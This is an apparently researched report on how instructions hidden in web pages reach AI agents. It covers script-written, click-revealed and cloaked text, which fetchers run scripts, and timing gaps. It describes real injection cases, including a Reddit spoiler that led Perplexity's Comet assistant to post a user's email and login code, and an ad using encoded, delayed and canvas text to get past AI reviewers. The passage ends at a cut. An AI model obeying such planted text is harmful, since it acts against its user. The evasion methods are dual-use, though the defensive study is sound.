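# Hidden instructions to AI agents in script-rendered and interaction-gated web content

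## How a web page becomes text for an AI system

Some web pages contain instructions meant for AI systems, in text that human visitors never see. An AI assistant that summarises an article or books a flight works from whatever its tools extract from the page, and a planted sentence in that extract can redirect it. In this attack, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*, someone puts instructions into content that an AI system reads while working for someone else, so that the system follows them instead of its user. In harder cases, the text is in the page only after a script runs, after someone clicks, or when the site classifies its visitor as an AI agent. A person, a security scanner and an AI system can then get different text from the same address.

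The weakness comes from how language models take their input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. The system puts the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV into a single prompt, so a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate can take effect as though the recruiter had written it.

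Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a form field and the database runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database never runs it as code. Language models have no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the page text form one sequence of tokens (word fragments), from which the model predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text with tags, or by training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. David C thinks these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and sees a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, though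 a better architecture could change that. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a large measurement of injected instructions on the public web, likewise attributes the problem in current systems to applications mixing instructions and third-party data in one context without a reliable way to keep them apart.

So a great deal depends on which text gets into that context, and the answer changes several times while a page loads.

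### From the request to the screen

A hypothetical hotel page uses five harmless marker words. AMBER is in an ordinary paragraph, and BIRCH is in one that the page's styling hides. A script adds CEDAR while the page loads, and another adds DAHLIA when someone clicks "Cancellation terms". The hotel's server includes ELDER only when it classifies the visitor as an AI agent.

MDN's *Populating the page*, part of the web developer documentation that Mozilla hosts, describes the loading sequence. The browser looks up the server's numerical address, opens a connection, negotiates encryption and sends a request. The server replies with headers (lines of metadata that the browser does not display) and HTML (the page's markup). At this point AMBER and BIRCH have arrived. ELDER has also arrived if the server classified the visitor as an agent, since a server can choose its reply before sending it.

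The browser then parses the HTML into tags, attributes and text and assembles them into the document object model (DOM), a live tree of the page's elements. It starts on the first chunk, usually about 14 KB, without waiting for the rest. An ordinary script element stops the parser until the script has run, while one with an `async` or `defer` attribute lets parsing continue. The browser fetches scripts, images, advertisements and analytics code separately, often from other hosts.

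Scripts can read and change the DOM. Once the hotel's script has run, the DOM contains both AMBER and CEDAR, although CEDAR was never in the server's HTML. Some scripts run only after the browser has fired its "load" event and painted the page, so there is no fixed moment at which a page's text is complete.

Meanwhile, the browser turns the style rules (CSS) into a separate tree and combines it with the DOM to make a render tree. The render tree leaves out any element with the style `display: none`, including the one that contains BIRCH. It keeps elements with `visibility: hidden` because they still take up space. The browser then computes the size and position of every box (layout) and fills in the pixels (paint). BIRCH doesn't appear on the screen, but it is still in the DOM.

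Then a person clicks "Cancellation terms". The click triggers a script that adds DAHLIA to the DOM, and the browser repeats any layout and painting the change requires. A page can keep changing this way for as long as it stays open.

### The accessibility tree and the page snapshot

The browser also keeps a simplified version of the DOM, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers, and many AI agents read it too. Each object in the tree has a name, a description, a role and a state, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. The hotel's "Cancellation terms" control might appear there as a button in the collapsed state. The browser updates the accessibility tree whenever it updates the DOM.

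The accessibility tree does not match the screen exactly. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from the web standards consortium W3C, shows that the tree leaves out a heading with `display: none` but keeps one positioned far off the edge of the screen. Text with `visibility: hidden` also drops out, according to MDN's *ARIA* documentation. A page author can remove a visible element from the tree with one attribute, `aria-hidden`. The text of a heading with `display: none` can still enter the tree if another element uses the heading as a label, because the text then becomes that element's name. Because the tree keeps off-screen text, blind visitors with screen readers may hear text that sighted visitors never see.

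Tools that extract plain text from the DOM also return different text, even from the same page at the same instant. MDN's *Node* entry on the `textContent` property explains that it returns the text of every element, including hidden ones, whereas `innerText` takes styling into account and leaves out hidden text. A developer who chooses between them is therefore deciding, perhaps without realizing it, whether BIRCH reaches the model.

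The model ultimately receives a snapshot of the page at one moment, as text, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or some mixture. In the *Getting Started* guide for Playwright, a browser-automation tool that AI assistants can operate, an assistant opens a demonstration to-do list. The first snapshot contains a heading and an empty text box. The assistant types "Buy groceries" and submits it, and the next snapshot contains a list item with those words, a checkbox and the line "1 item left", none of which was in the page before the assistant acted. Playwright's *Snapshots* documentation says that most of its tools return a fresh snapshot after every action, and that a developer can restrict a snapshot to part of the page or to a certain depth of the tree. Screenshots supplement these snapshots where the layout matters, as with charts.

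Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, a study of attacks that lure agents into logging in on fake pages, put this cycle into notation. Let *w*ₜ be the state of the page at step *t*. The agent receives an observation

*s*ₜ = *O*(*w*ₜ) = (*h*ₜ, *i*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is the textual or structural part (HTML, DOM or accessibility tree) and *i*ₜ is the screenshot. It then chooses an action

*a*ₜ = Π(*s*ₜ, *T*, *B*, *H*ₜ),

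where Π stands for the agent and its model together, *T* is the user's task, *B* is background information such as the user's details, and *H*ₜ is the history of earlier observations and actions. Someone who changes *w*ₜ can change *a*ₜ while the task, the history and the agent all stay the same. The extraction step *O* matters just as much, since a planted sentence that *O* discards has no effect. And because the page responds to clicks, *w*ₜ itself depends on what the agent did earlier.

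### Three kinds of AI reader

A *static fetcher* reads the page at the start of the sequence, downloading the HTML and extracting text without running the scripts. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which supplies web pages to its Claude models, is one example. According to its documentation, it does not currently support sites that JavaScript renders dynamically. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy tried the tool on a long programming tutorial and got back the title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a dropdown menu. The code examples, which the site loads by script, were missing. This was one person's test, with Claude interpreting the results, but the outcome is consistent with the documentation. The tool also caches pages, so the text may date from an earlier visit.

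A *rendering fetcher* opens the page in a browser, usually a headless one (run by a program without a visible window), lets the scripts run, and then takes the resulting text without otherwise interacting with the page. Khodayari and colleagues used a similar setup to judge whether people could see the planted text they had found, loading each page in headless Chrome and waiting 30 seconds before inspecting it. Any rendering fetcher has to stop waiting at some point, and it misses text that scripts add after that.

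A *browser agent* takes a snapshot of the page, then clicks, types or scrolls, and repeats this cycle until it finishes the task or gives up. It can therefore read text that its own click caused to appear.

For the hotel's page, the differences work out as follows.

| Marker word | How it enters the page | Static fetcher | Rendering fetcher | Browser agent | Sighted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
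| AMBER | ordinary text in the served HTML | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BIRCH | served HTML, with `display: none` | usually | depends on how it extracts text | from the raw DOM, but not from the accessibility tree or a screenshot | no |
| CEDAR | a script adds it during loading | no | yes, if the script finishes in time | yes, once the script has run | yes |
| DAHLIA | a script adds it after a click | no | no | only after it clicks | only after a click |
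| ELDER | the server sends it to supposed AI agents | if the server recognises it | if the server recognises it | if the server recognises it | no |

### Conditional text and text that is merely invisible

CEDAR appears only after a script runs, DAHLIA only after the visitor interacts with the page, and ELDER only if the server classifies the visitor as an agent. BIRCH is in every reply the server sends, but styling keeps it off the screen. An investigator can find BIRCH by searching the text of one saved reply. The same search would miss CEDAR and DAHLIA, and would find ELDER only if the server had misclassified the investigator as an agent.

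A web page can hide text from view in many ways, and the method affects which readers still receive it. Khodayari and colleagues counted 2,397 planted instructions with too little contrast against their background and only 281 that used `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`. The difference matters to an agent that reads the accessibility tree, because low-contrast text stays in the tree, while those two CSS settings normally remove it.

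Interaction is the least clear-cut of the conditions, because "the text appears when you click" can describe two arrangements. A script may add the text at the click, as with DAHLIA, in which case nobody receives it before then. Or the text may be in the DOM from the start, inside a collapsed panel that the click opens. A person has to click in either case, but a tool that extracts hidden text gets the panel's contents without clicking.

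Both legitimate shopping sites and scams use clicks to reveal content. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" in which clicking a discount button reveals a "Buy Now" button. The same page contained a hidden prompt urging AI advertisement reviewers to approve it. The click revealed only the purchase button, so the page used both techniques but did not hide the prompt behind the click. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

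*Cloaking* means showing different text to different visitors. The server can choose a version based on traits of the request, or a script can inspect the browser and decide what to write. The motive need not be hostile. Khodayari and colleagues mention cloaking as a way for publishers to keep content from AI scrapers, though few sites had adopted it.

### Who can plant what

A site's owner can create all three conditions, and so can an intruder who takes over the server. The supplier of an embedded script, such as one for analytics or a chat window, can do almost as much. The script normally has the same access to the DOM as the site's own code, so it can write text, wait for clicks and examine the visitor's browser, but it cannot change the HTML that the site's server sends. An advertisement in a separate frame can do less, because the browser confines its code to that frame. However, Playwright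 includes elements from embedded frames in its snapshots, so the advertiser's text may still reach the model alongside the publisher's.

People who contribute content to someone else's site have fewer ways to hide instructions, because a well-built site removes code from what they submit and keeps the text. In the archive of web pages that Khodayari and colleagues used to estimate prevalence, site operators accounted for 9,731 of the 12,075 confirmed instructions (80.6%). Contributors of hosted material such as job postings accounted for 17.6%, and commenters and other users for 1.8%. These shares cover only text in the archived server replies, not text that scripts added later.

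A commenter who cannot run code on a site may still be able to hide instructions using the site's own interface. In *Agentic Browser Security*, an August 2025 post from the browser maker Brave, Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader chooses to reveal it. They asked Comet, a browser from Perplexity with an AI assistant, to summarise the page. The assistant read the covered text and followed it, obtaining the user's email address and a one-time login code and posting both as a reply to the comment. Brave had a commercial interest in the finding because it was developing a competing assistant, but it reported the flaw to Perplexity before publishing, and Perplexity acknowledged it and issued a fix. Brave tested again after publishing and found the fix incomplete.

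## Which AI systems run a page's scripts, and when they read the result

CEDAR, the word that a script added to the hotel's page, can reach an AI system only if the system's tools run scripts. Many tools don't, and a single company may operate several that behave differently, so a test of one doesn't show how the others behave. For example, the company might have a crawler that builds a search index, a fetcher that opens links users paste into a chat, and an agent that operates a browser.

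One reason so many tools skip the scripts is probably that running them takes more time and means processing more data. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 8,800 URLs in October 2026 with both a simple HTTP client and headless Chromium. The median fetch took 1.6 seconds with the client and 19.7 seconds with the browser. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026), a proposal for new web retrieval infrastructure for AI agents, reports that a tool that ignored scripts had to process 761 KB of decompressed HTML for the top five search results of a typical query, while a full browser had to process 18.1 MB.

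On most pages, a simple client that doesn't run scripts loses little. In Zhang's study, both the simple client and a browser received the main content of 3,307 pages, and on the median page the simple client had 98.5% of the browser's sentences and numerical facts. But when the browser received a page's main content, the simple client's copy was unusable 11.4% of the time, usually because the page was an empty frame until its scripts ran or because the site had sent a bot check instead. *Semantics Delivery Network* reports much greater losses, with at least 39% of 500 URLs from search results losing over half their text without JavaScript. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the samples differ and Zhang counted main content while *Semantics Delivery Network* counted text.

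### What the vendors document

Anthropic documents a limit on JavaScript-rendered sites for its web fetch tool, including the newer version 20260318. Since an earlier 2026 version, Claude has been able to write and run code that picks out the relevant parts of a fetched page. That code works on text the tool has already fetched and does not run the page's scripts.

OpenAI lists four automated visitors in its *Overview of OpenAI Crawlers*. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training data, and OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. OAI-AdsBot checks the landing pages of advertisements that companies submit to ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User visits pages when needed to answer a user's question. The overview gives each visitor's purpose, identifying string and network addresses, but not whether it runs scripts. This omission matters most for OAI-AdsBot, because if it reads only the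 served HTML, its safety check would miss anything a script adds later.

OAI-SearchBot's identifying string includes the name of a Chrome browser, but any program can send such a string. OpenAI's separate guidance for advertisers mentions JavaScript challenges, which some sites use to check that a visitor is human by having the browser run a script. A crawler that runs no scripts would fail such a challenge, but an automated browser might fail too, so neither the string nor the guidance shows whether OAI-SearchBot runs scripts.

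Googlebot, Google's search crawler, renders pages with a system called the Web Rendering Service. Google's Martin Splitt said in an interview that Gemini uses the same service, according to Advanced Web Ranking's *Trust the Log, Not the Chatbot*. Gemini's tool for reading a URL takes the page from a cache of Google's index if it is there and otherwise fetches it live, according to Google documentation cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI search services retrieve pages. Gemini could therefore receive script-written text that Googlebot had rendered days earlier, even if its own live fetch ran no scripts. Google uses a separate identity, Google-Agent, for visits in which an AI system fills in forms and clicks buttons for a user. Advanced Web Ranking dates it to March 2026 and lists Gemini Agent and AI Mode as its current users.

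Perplexity, too, has one crawler for its search index (PerplexityBot) and one fetcher for live requests (Perplexity-User). This report's evidence on whether they run scripts comes from third-party tests.

Browser agents such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's Comet work through a real browser, which runs a page's scripts. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this in browser agents in general. Between January and May 2026, the researchers sent six AI web agents to test sites with various defences against bots. Some agents got past every defence, including Anubis, which makes each visitor solve a computational puzzle, normally by running the site's script. The researchers class ChatGPT-User with simple HTTP scrapers that cannot run scripts.

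Developers who want script-written text without a full agent can use a rendering service or library. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose fetch tool originally made plain HTTP requests. The tool failed on documentation sites that build their pages with scripts, so the developers switched to Crawl4AI, a crawling library that uses Playwright to run a browser. Switching in this way also exposes the model to any instructions that scripts write into the page.

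Firecrawl compared its rendering service with Anthropic's web fetch tool by having Claude Opus 5.5 answer questions about web pages. On JavaScript-rendered pages, Claude was right 90% of the time with Firecrawl and 10% of the time with web fetch. The exact size of the gap may be unreliable because Firecrawl designed the comparison and sells one of the two products, but the direction is consistent with Anthropic's own documentation.

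### What the tests found

Many claims about AI crawlers go back to Vercel's *The rise of the AI crawler*, an analysis of traffic logs from late 2024. In those logs, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and the crawlers of Meta, ByteDance and the public web archive Common Crawl did not run scripts. Googlebot and Apple's crawler did. Script files still made up 11.5% of the requests from ChatGPT's crawlers and 23.84% of those from Claude's, so a request for a script in a server log doesn't show that the visitor ran it. The data are now about two years old and mainly of historical interest.

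More recent tests have used marker words or secret codes, which an assistant can report only if it has received the text. In March 2026, Writesonic's *AI crawler study* put 62 invented words on one page, each in a different kind of location, and asked six assistants what they found. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini returned none of the words that scripts had written. Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok returned some. When scripts added words after set delays, Copilot returned those that appeared within half a second, DeepSeek within two seconds and Grok within three. No assistant returned the word that appeared after five seconds. Writesonic sells software that tracks companies' visibility in AI answers, and it tested only one page, so the exact cut-offs may not hold elsewhere.

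Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* tested twelve assistants, giving each its own secret link to a page whose served HTML contained a false reference number. A script then fetched the real number from a second address on the server and wrote it over the false one. The real number appeared in neither the HTML nor the script file, so an assistant could get it only if its tools ran the script. Andre Alpar's team gave each assistant a single prompt and compared the answers with the server log. The article is undated, but Advanced Web Ranking was discussing the test after May 2026.

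ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta AI, Copilot and Grok reported the decoy, while DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral reported the real number. Perplexity claimed that it couldn't access the page, although the log showed that its crawler had already fetched it.

Chen and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests between September and November 2026, through the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They made five versions of a page with unguessable codes and repeated each test at least three times. One version had the codes in ordinary HTML. Two had them scrambled inside a script, one in the page and the other in a separate file, so a tool had to run the script to unscramble them. Another had readable codes in a block of data that a script copied into the page. The last had the codes in JSON-LD, structured data that describes a page to search engines.

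All three services returned only the codes in the ordinary HTML. None requested the separate script file, not even xAI, whose fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome. The data-block and JSON-LD codes were also missing, although a static fetcher had received them as readable text. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the fetchers delete everything inside script elements before the page reaches the model, though they could observe only the answers. Writesonic likewise found that comments and variables inside scripts reached none of its six assistants.

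The tests gave conflicting results for two products. Writesonic found that Copilot ran scripts, while Search Engine World concluded that it downloaded the script without running it. The difference may come from Search Engine World's decoy, which detects that a script ran only if the script contacts the server. If Copilot ran the script but blocked or abandoned its network request, the log would have looked the same. Writesonic also rated Copilot among the worst at reading content that a page loads from a server after the initial render.

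The results for Grok are less consistent. In Writesonic's test, it returned words written by a script. In Search Engine World's test, one of its machines ran the script, yet the answer contained the decoy. Chen and colleagues saw no sign that it ran scripts when they tested it through xAI's API. Writesonic suspects that Grok uses two different crawlers, which would account for all three results. The tests also differed in date and interface, and Chen and colleagues didn't repeat their script test on the Grok app.

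Test results for Gemini also appear to conflict. In October 2025, the firm searchVIU found that Gemini could report a price that appeared on the page only after a script ran. Advanced Web Ranking's explanation is that Google could already have rendered and indexed searchVIU's page, whereas Search Engine World used a secret link that Google had never seen. This is plausible and fits Google's documentation, but nobody seems to have confirmed it for searchVIU's page.

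| Reader | Does it run page scripts? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web fetch tool | No | Anthropic's documentation; Chen and colleagues, late 2026 |
| ChatGPT and Claude, given a link | No | Writesonic, March 2026; Search Engine World |
| GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot | Not covered in OpenAI's overview; no in late 2024 | OpenAI; Vercel |
| OAI-AdsBot | Not covered in OpenAI's overview | OpenAI |
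| Googlebot | Yes | Google's Martin Splitt, via Advanced Web Ranking |
| Gemini, given a link | No on a live fetch, but it may use a copy that Googlebot rendered | Writesonic; Search Engine World; Advanced Web Ranking |
| Perplexity, given a link | No | Search Engine World |
| Copilot | Disputed | Writesonic against Search Engine World |
| Grok | Mixed results in the app; no through the programming interface | Writesonic; Search Engine World; Chen and colleagues |
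| DeepSeek | Yes | Writesonic; Search Engine World |
| ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral | Yes | Search Engine World, one prompt each |
| Common Crawl | No in late 2024 | Vercel |
| Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT agent and Comet | Yes | They operate a real browser |

### The moment of reading

Two tools that both run scripts can still return different text, mainly because they extract it at different times. Suppose that a piece of text enters the page at time *w* and that a script deletes it at time *d* (for most text, never). A tool that extracts the text at time *r* can receive it only if

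*w* ≤ *r* < *d*.

Text in the served HTML has *w* = 0. A static fetcher reads the served HTML, so its *r* is 0 however long it takes.

Another hypothetical page, for a ferry company, has five harmless marker words. ANCHOR is in an ordinary paragraph. BARREL is in a `noscript` element, which holds substitute content for browsers with scripts switched off. COMPASS is in the served HTML, but a script directly below deletes it before the browser paints the page. Another script adds DECK when the browser fires the load event, and a timer adds ENGINE five seconds later. A tool might read this page at any of the following moments.

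- At the first response, when a static fetcher gets ANCHOR, COMPASS and possibly BARREL.
- At the load event, which the browser fires once it has the page and the images, style sheets and scripts that the page initially requested. A tool that reads just after the event's scripts have run gets ANCHOR and DECK. ENGINE is still five seconds away.
- When the network goes quiet. Zhang's browser waited for network requests to stop, for up to eight seconds. A timer makes no requests, so the ferry page's network would probably go quiet too early for ENGINE. If the page also had a chat widget that always had a request to its server in progress, the network would never go quiet, so the tool would wait the full eight seconds and would probably get it.
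- After a fixed wait. A tool that always waited ten seconds after the load event would get ENGINE, and one that waited two seconds would miss it.
- After each action, as browser agents do. An agent that reads the page at the load event and then spends six seconds choosing its next click will find ENGINE in its next snapshot. If it answers the user from the first snapshot, it never receives the word.

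A website may delay text for ordinary reasons, such as a slow price lookup, but an attacker can also delay it deliberately. A tool that waits longer doesn't always get more text, because scripts also remove text. An agent that takes several snapshots receives any text present in at least one of them, including text that has since disappeared from the page.

Tools that read a page at the same moment can also return different text. In Writesonic's test, only Copilot returned text from the shadow DOM, a part of the page that a component keeps separate from the rest, or from a frame whose contents were written directly into the page's HTML. DeepSeek and Grok, the other two assistants that ran scripts, missed this text even though they had longer time limits than Copilot. None of the six assistants found text that a script loads only when a visitor scrolls down to it.

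Browser agents also differ in how they represent the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree give the model information at different times. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains why many developers avoid the raw DOM. In its example, a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines of HTML. An accessibility snapshot is much shorter, but on poorly labelled sites it can omit important controls, including buttons that open menus and date pickers.

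Even a careful rendering setup misses some text. Zhang compared the headless browser's text with what a person saw in a normal desktop browser and found that the headless browser had missed main content on 3 of 47 pages. The headless browser also failed to receive the main content on 6.5% of the pages where the simple client received it, mostly because rendering failed or returned no text, or because the site showed the browser a block page, an unfilled frame or a consent notice.

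Assistants may also read a cached copy of a page instead of the current version. Chen and colleagues changed pages after a service had fetched them, then asked the service about them again. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the changes after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's stayed out of date for a day or more. All three services also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another. An assistant could therefore receive an instruction hours after the site had removed it, from a copy fetched for someone else. Anthropic's tool returns the retrieval time with each page, so an investigator can check the copy's age. In a test on about 90 frequently changing homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old.

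### Text that scripts hide from people

A tool that runs no scripts isn't necessarily safer. It receives none of the text that scripts write, but it does receive text that scripts would have removed. On the ferry page, for example, every static fetcher receives COMPASS, which a script removes for ordinary visitors.

Search Engine World's decoy was a harmless version of this. Seven of the twelve assistants reported a number that the page's script replaces in a normal browser. They hadn't made the number up, because every page also contained a unique string that assistants returned whenever they had actually fetched the page. Legitimate sites also use scripts to replace text, such as a loading message or an outdated price. An attacker could put an instruction in the same place in the HTML, and a person who looked at the finished page, or even searched its live DOM, would not find it.

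Text in a `noscript` element has a similar effect. The text is usually harmless, such as a request to turn on JavaScript. A static fetcher runs no scripts, so a tool that keeps this text is using the element more or less as intended. Four of the six assistants Writesonic tested returned the marker word from `noscript`. Only three of the six ran no scripts, so at least one that ran them also returned the word. Writesonic mentions that Grok does this occasionally.

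The way browsers handle `noscript` probably explains how a script-running tool could return its text. With scripts on, the browser doesn't display the element but keeps its contents in the DOM as plain text, so a tool that extracts text with `textContent` gets it. Other tools save the DOM as HTML after the scripts have run and pass it to a separate converter. If the converter treats `noscript` like any other element, the tool returns BARREL. Writesonic didn't establish which of these happened. It found the same score, four out of six, for text in `template` elements, which browsers don't display until a script copies it into the page.

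Static fetchers don't pass on everything in the served HTML. In Writesonic's test, HTML comments reached none of the six assistants, and neither did most metadata, although page titles reached five. About 70% of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers. These assistants' converters would probably remove many of them, though Writesonic didn't test HTTP headers, and a custom tool might give its model the raw HTML. xAI's fetcher also cut off pages after the first half megabyte, according to Chen and colleagues, but the median homepage they measured was 158 KB, so this limit will rarely matter.

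For the ferry page, the results are as follows.

| Marker word | Static fetcher | Rendering fetcher that reads at the load event | Browser agent that reads again later | Person with scripts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR: ordinary text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BARREL: in a `noscript` element | often, depending on the converter | usually not, but some extraction methods keep it | not from the accessibility tree or a screenshot | no |
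| COMPASS: in the served HTML, then deleted by a script | yes | no | no | no |
| DECK: added at the load event | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ENGINE: added five seconds later | no | no | yes, if it takes a snapshot after that | yes, after five seconds |

Only ANCHOR reaches both a static fetcher that keeps `noscript` text and a person who stays on the page for five seconds. The fetcher also gets BARREL and COMPASS, while the person also sees DECK and ENGINE. The browser agent gets closest to what the person sees, if it is still reading when ENGINE appears.

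## Instructions that a script writes after the page loads

If the scripts that added DECK and ENGINE to the ferry company's page contained both words in plain form, a search of the scripts would have found them. But a script can also build its text from pieces that such a search wouldn't match, so the instruction becomes readable only when a browser runs the script.

### From stored code to page snapshot

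Suppose a shop's page loads a chat widget from an outside supplier, and the widget's script adds the harmless word LANTERN to the page. The supplier can store the word in a separate script file that the shop's HTML mentions only by its address, so anyone who saves the HTML and searches it for the word won't find it. The supplier can also encode the word in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. LANTERN becomes TEFOVEVSTg==, so searching the script file for the original word fails too. Base64 is weak grounds for suspicion, because ordinary sites use it for small images and settings.

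When run in the browser, the script decodes the word or assembles it from fragments. A scanner that reads code without running it has to work out the result. It can easily undo one layer of Base64, but it cannot work out text that the script will later request from the supplier's server.

The script then inserts LANTERN into the DOM as ordinary text, so a tool that searches the live DOM will now find it. Styling can still keep the word off the screen, as with BIRCH, and hide it from a reviewer who works from screenshots.

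Finally, the AI system's tool takes its snapshot. If the script then deletes the word, an investigator who later inspects the DOM will not find it, even though the model has already received it.

Static fetchers, including those that ChatGPT and Claude use to open a pasted link, do not receive instructions assembled at runtime, so an attacker who relied on this method alone would mainly reach browser agents and the assistants that run scripts. The encoding also does not hide the instructions from a scanner that runs the scripts and takes the same kind of snapshot at the same moment as the agent, because that scanner receives the decoded text too.

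### Frames, shadow trees and canvases

The script also determines where in the page the word goes. A frame holds a separate document with its own DOM, so a tool that extracts text only from the main document misses any text inside the frame. If the frame comes from another site, the browser also stops the shop's scripts, including any monitoring script it installs, from reading the frame's contents. Software that controls the browser from outside, such as Playwright, doesn't have this restriction.

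A component's shadow tree, or shadow DOM, has a similar effect. Properties such as `textContent` stop at its boundary, while the accessibility tree normally includes its contents. Both placements hide text from simple scanners, but also from many AI systems, including five of the six assistants in Writesonic's test.

A canvas is an area where a script draws pixels. If the script draws LANTERN there, the letters exist only as an image, and a search of the DOM finds an empty canvas element. The table applies when the word is on the visible part of the page.

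| Where the script puts the word | Text extracted from the main document | Accessibility snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paragraph | yes | yes | yes |
| A frame | no | yes, if the tool includes frames | yes |
| A shadow tree | no | usually | yes |
| A canvas | no | only if the page supplies alternative text | yes, if the model can read the image |

### The advertisement with 24 injection attempts

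The fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" combined many of these techniques. Unit 42 first reported it in December 2025 and knew of no earlier real-world attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer with injected instructions. The page contained 24 attempts to instruct the reviewer to approve the advertisement. Its builders labelled the techniques in the HTML, beginning with "Layer 1" for text at font size zero.

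Most of the techniques needed no script. The page hid text by setting it in the background colour, moving it off the screen, and storing it in HTML attributes and image data. To defeat filters that look for particular English words, some copies put invisible characters between the letters or used look-alike letters from other alphabets. Others repeated the command in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, or imitated the structured output of a review system with a fake "approved" result.

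The page also used a script that decoded Base64 text in the browser and inserted it into the DOM in invisible, off-screen elements. This kept the readable instruction out of the initial HTML, which is all that some tools inspect. A timer delayed the decoding to outlast scanners that stop after a set time. A script also drew text on a canvas. Unit 42 thinks some scrapers could still recover this text through image recognition or accessibility features, though accessibility features would work only if the page also supplied the words as text.

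The timer could easily have worked against the attackers. If an AI advertisement reviewer loads each page once and moves on, a delay long enough to outlast a security scan may also outlast the reviewer's visit.

It's also unclear how much the 24 copies helped. Unit 42 reasons that if a security tool misses even one, that copy may still reach the model. This is true of a tool that removes suspicious passages one at a time. But a tool that rejects a page after finding any injected prompt could have rejected this page because of the zero-size text in the served HTML, in which case the script-written copies would have made no difference.

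The page has no confirmed success against a deployed advertisement checker, so it is good evidence only that someone tried runtime decoding, delay and canvas text against AI reviewers. It does not show which of the 24 attempts, if any, would have worked.

### A prompt in a script file

Unit 42's other script case, from the website llm7, is weaker evidence of concealment. The site loaded a JavaScript file that contained the prompt. Unit 42 interpreted the prompt as an attempt to make an AI system subscribe the user to a paid "Pro" plan without proper consent, by sending the user to a subscription page and starting a Google login. It classed the delivery method as dynamic execution, as it did the runtime decoding in the advertisement, and rated the severity as high.

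However, the file's address has the form that Next.js gives to its page files. Next.js, a framework for building websites from JavaScript components, routinely puts a page's visible text, such as headings and prices, in files like this one. The text in Unit 42's screenshot is consistent with that. It lists the Pro plan's request limits, speed and features, along with a subscription address and some instructions. Unit 42 never claims that visitors couldn't see this text. Next.js also usually includes a page's initial text in the served HTML, so a static fetcher could have received the prompt without running any script.

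The text may therefore have been part of an ordinary price list, with directions for customers who use AI agents. This is somewhat plausible because the listed features suggest that the company sells access to language models. Anyone could have checked by loading the page and looking under the Pro plan. Visible text can still be an injection, and it was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data. But the llm7 case doesn't show that anyone used a script to hide a prompt from people, so the advertisement is the only clear example of this among the cases that Unit 42 describes in detail.

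### Waiting until the scan is over

A delayed instruction gets past a scanner only if the AI system reads the page later than the scanner does. If the text enters the page at time *w* and stays there, the attacker needs

*r*(scanner) < *w* ≤ *r*(AI system),

where *r* is the last moment at which each of them reads the page.

Many AI systems don't wait long enough to see instructions that a script writes after a delay. Writesonic's results suggest that even a five-second delay would hide the instructions from all six assistants it tested when they open a link, leaving mainly browser agents exposed. Scanners can also wait. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds, so an attacker using a longer delay to avoid such a scan would need an agent that stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds.

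There is little direct evidence on how often delayed instructions work. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool that opens malicious test pages in a real browser and records whether an AI agent clicks a planted link. A language model then revises the page based on the result, and the tool tries again. Cohen lists timing as one of seven types of attack and gives the example of a script that adds a message after half a second, when the agent should already have read the page.

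Cohen gives an example of delayed insertion but no success rate for it. The study's breakdown of successful attacks has five categories, led by phishing emails at 42%, and timing is not among them. The abstract presents failure rates of 58% to 74% for AI browsers and extensions after ten rounds of revision as findings, but they come from a table that Cohen labels illustrative and describes as a projection. The agent in the demonstration was an in-house simulation.

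### When the page changes before the agent acts

A page can also change while the model is choosing its next action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

An instruction that appears during this gap can't influence the agent's pending action, because the model chose that action from an earlier snapshot. The agent will find the instruction in its next snapshot if the text is still there. But a change to the page's buttons or prices can alter what the pending action does, even without an instruction.

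Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw precisely. Let *s*(c) be the state of the page when the agent observes it and *s*(u) the state when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

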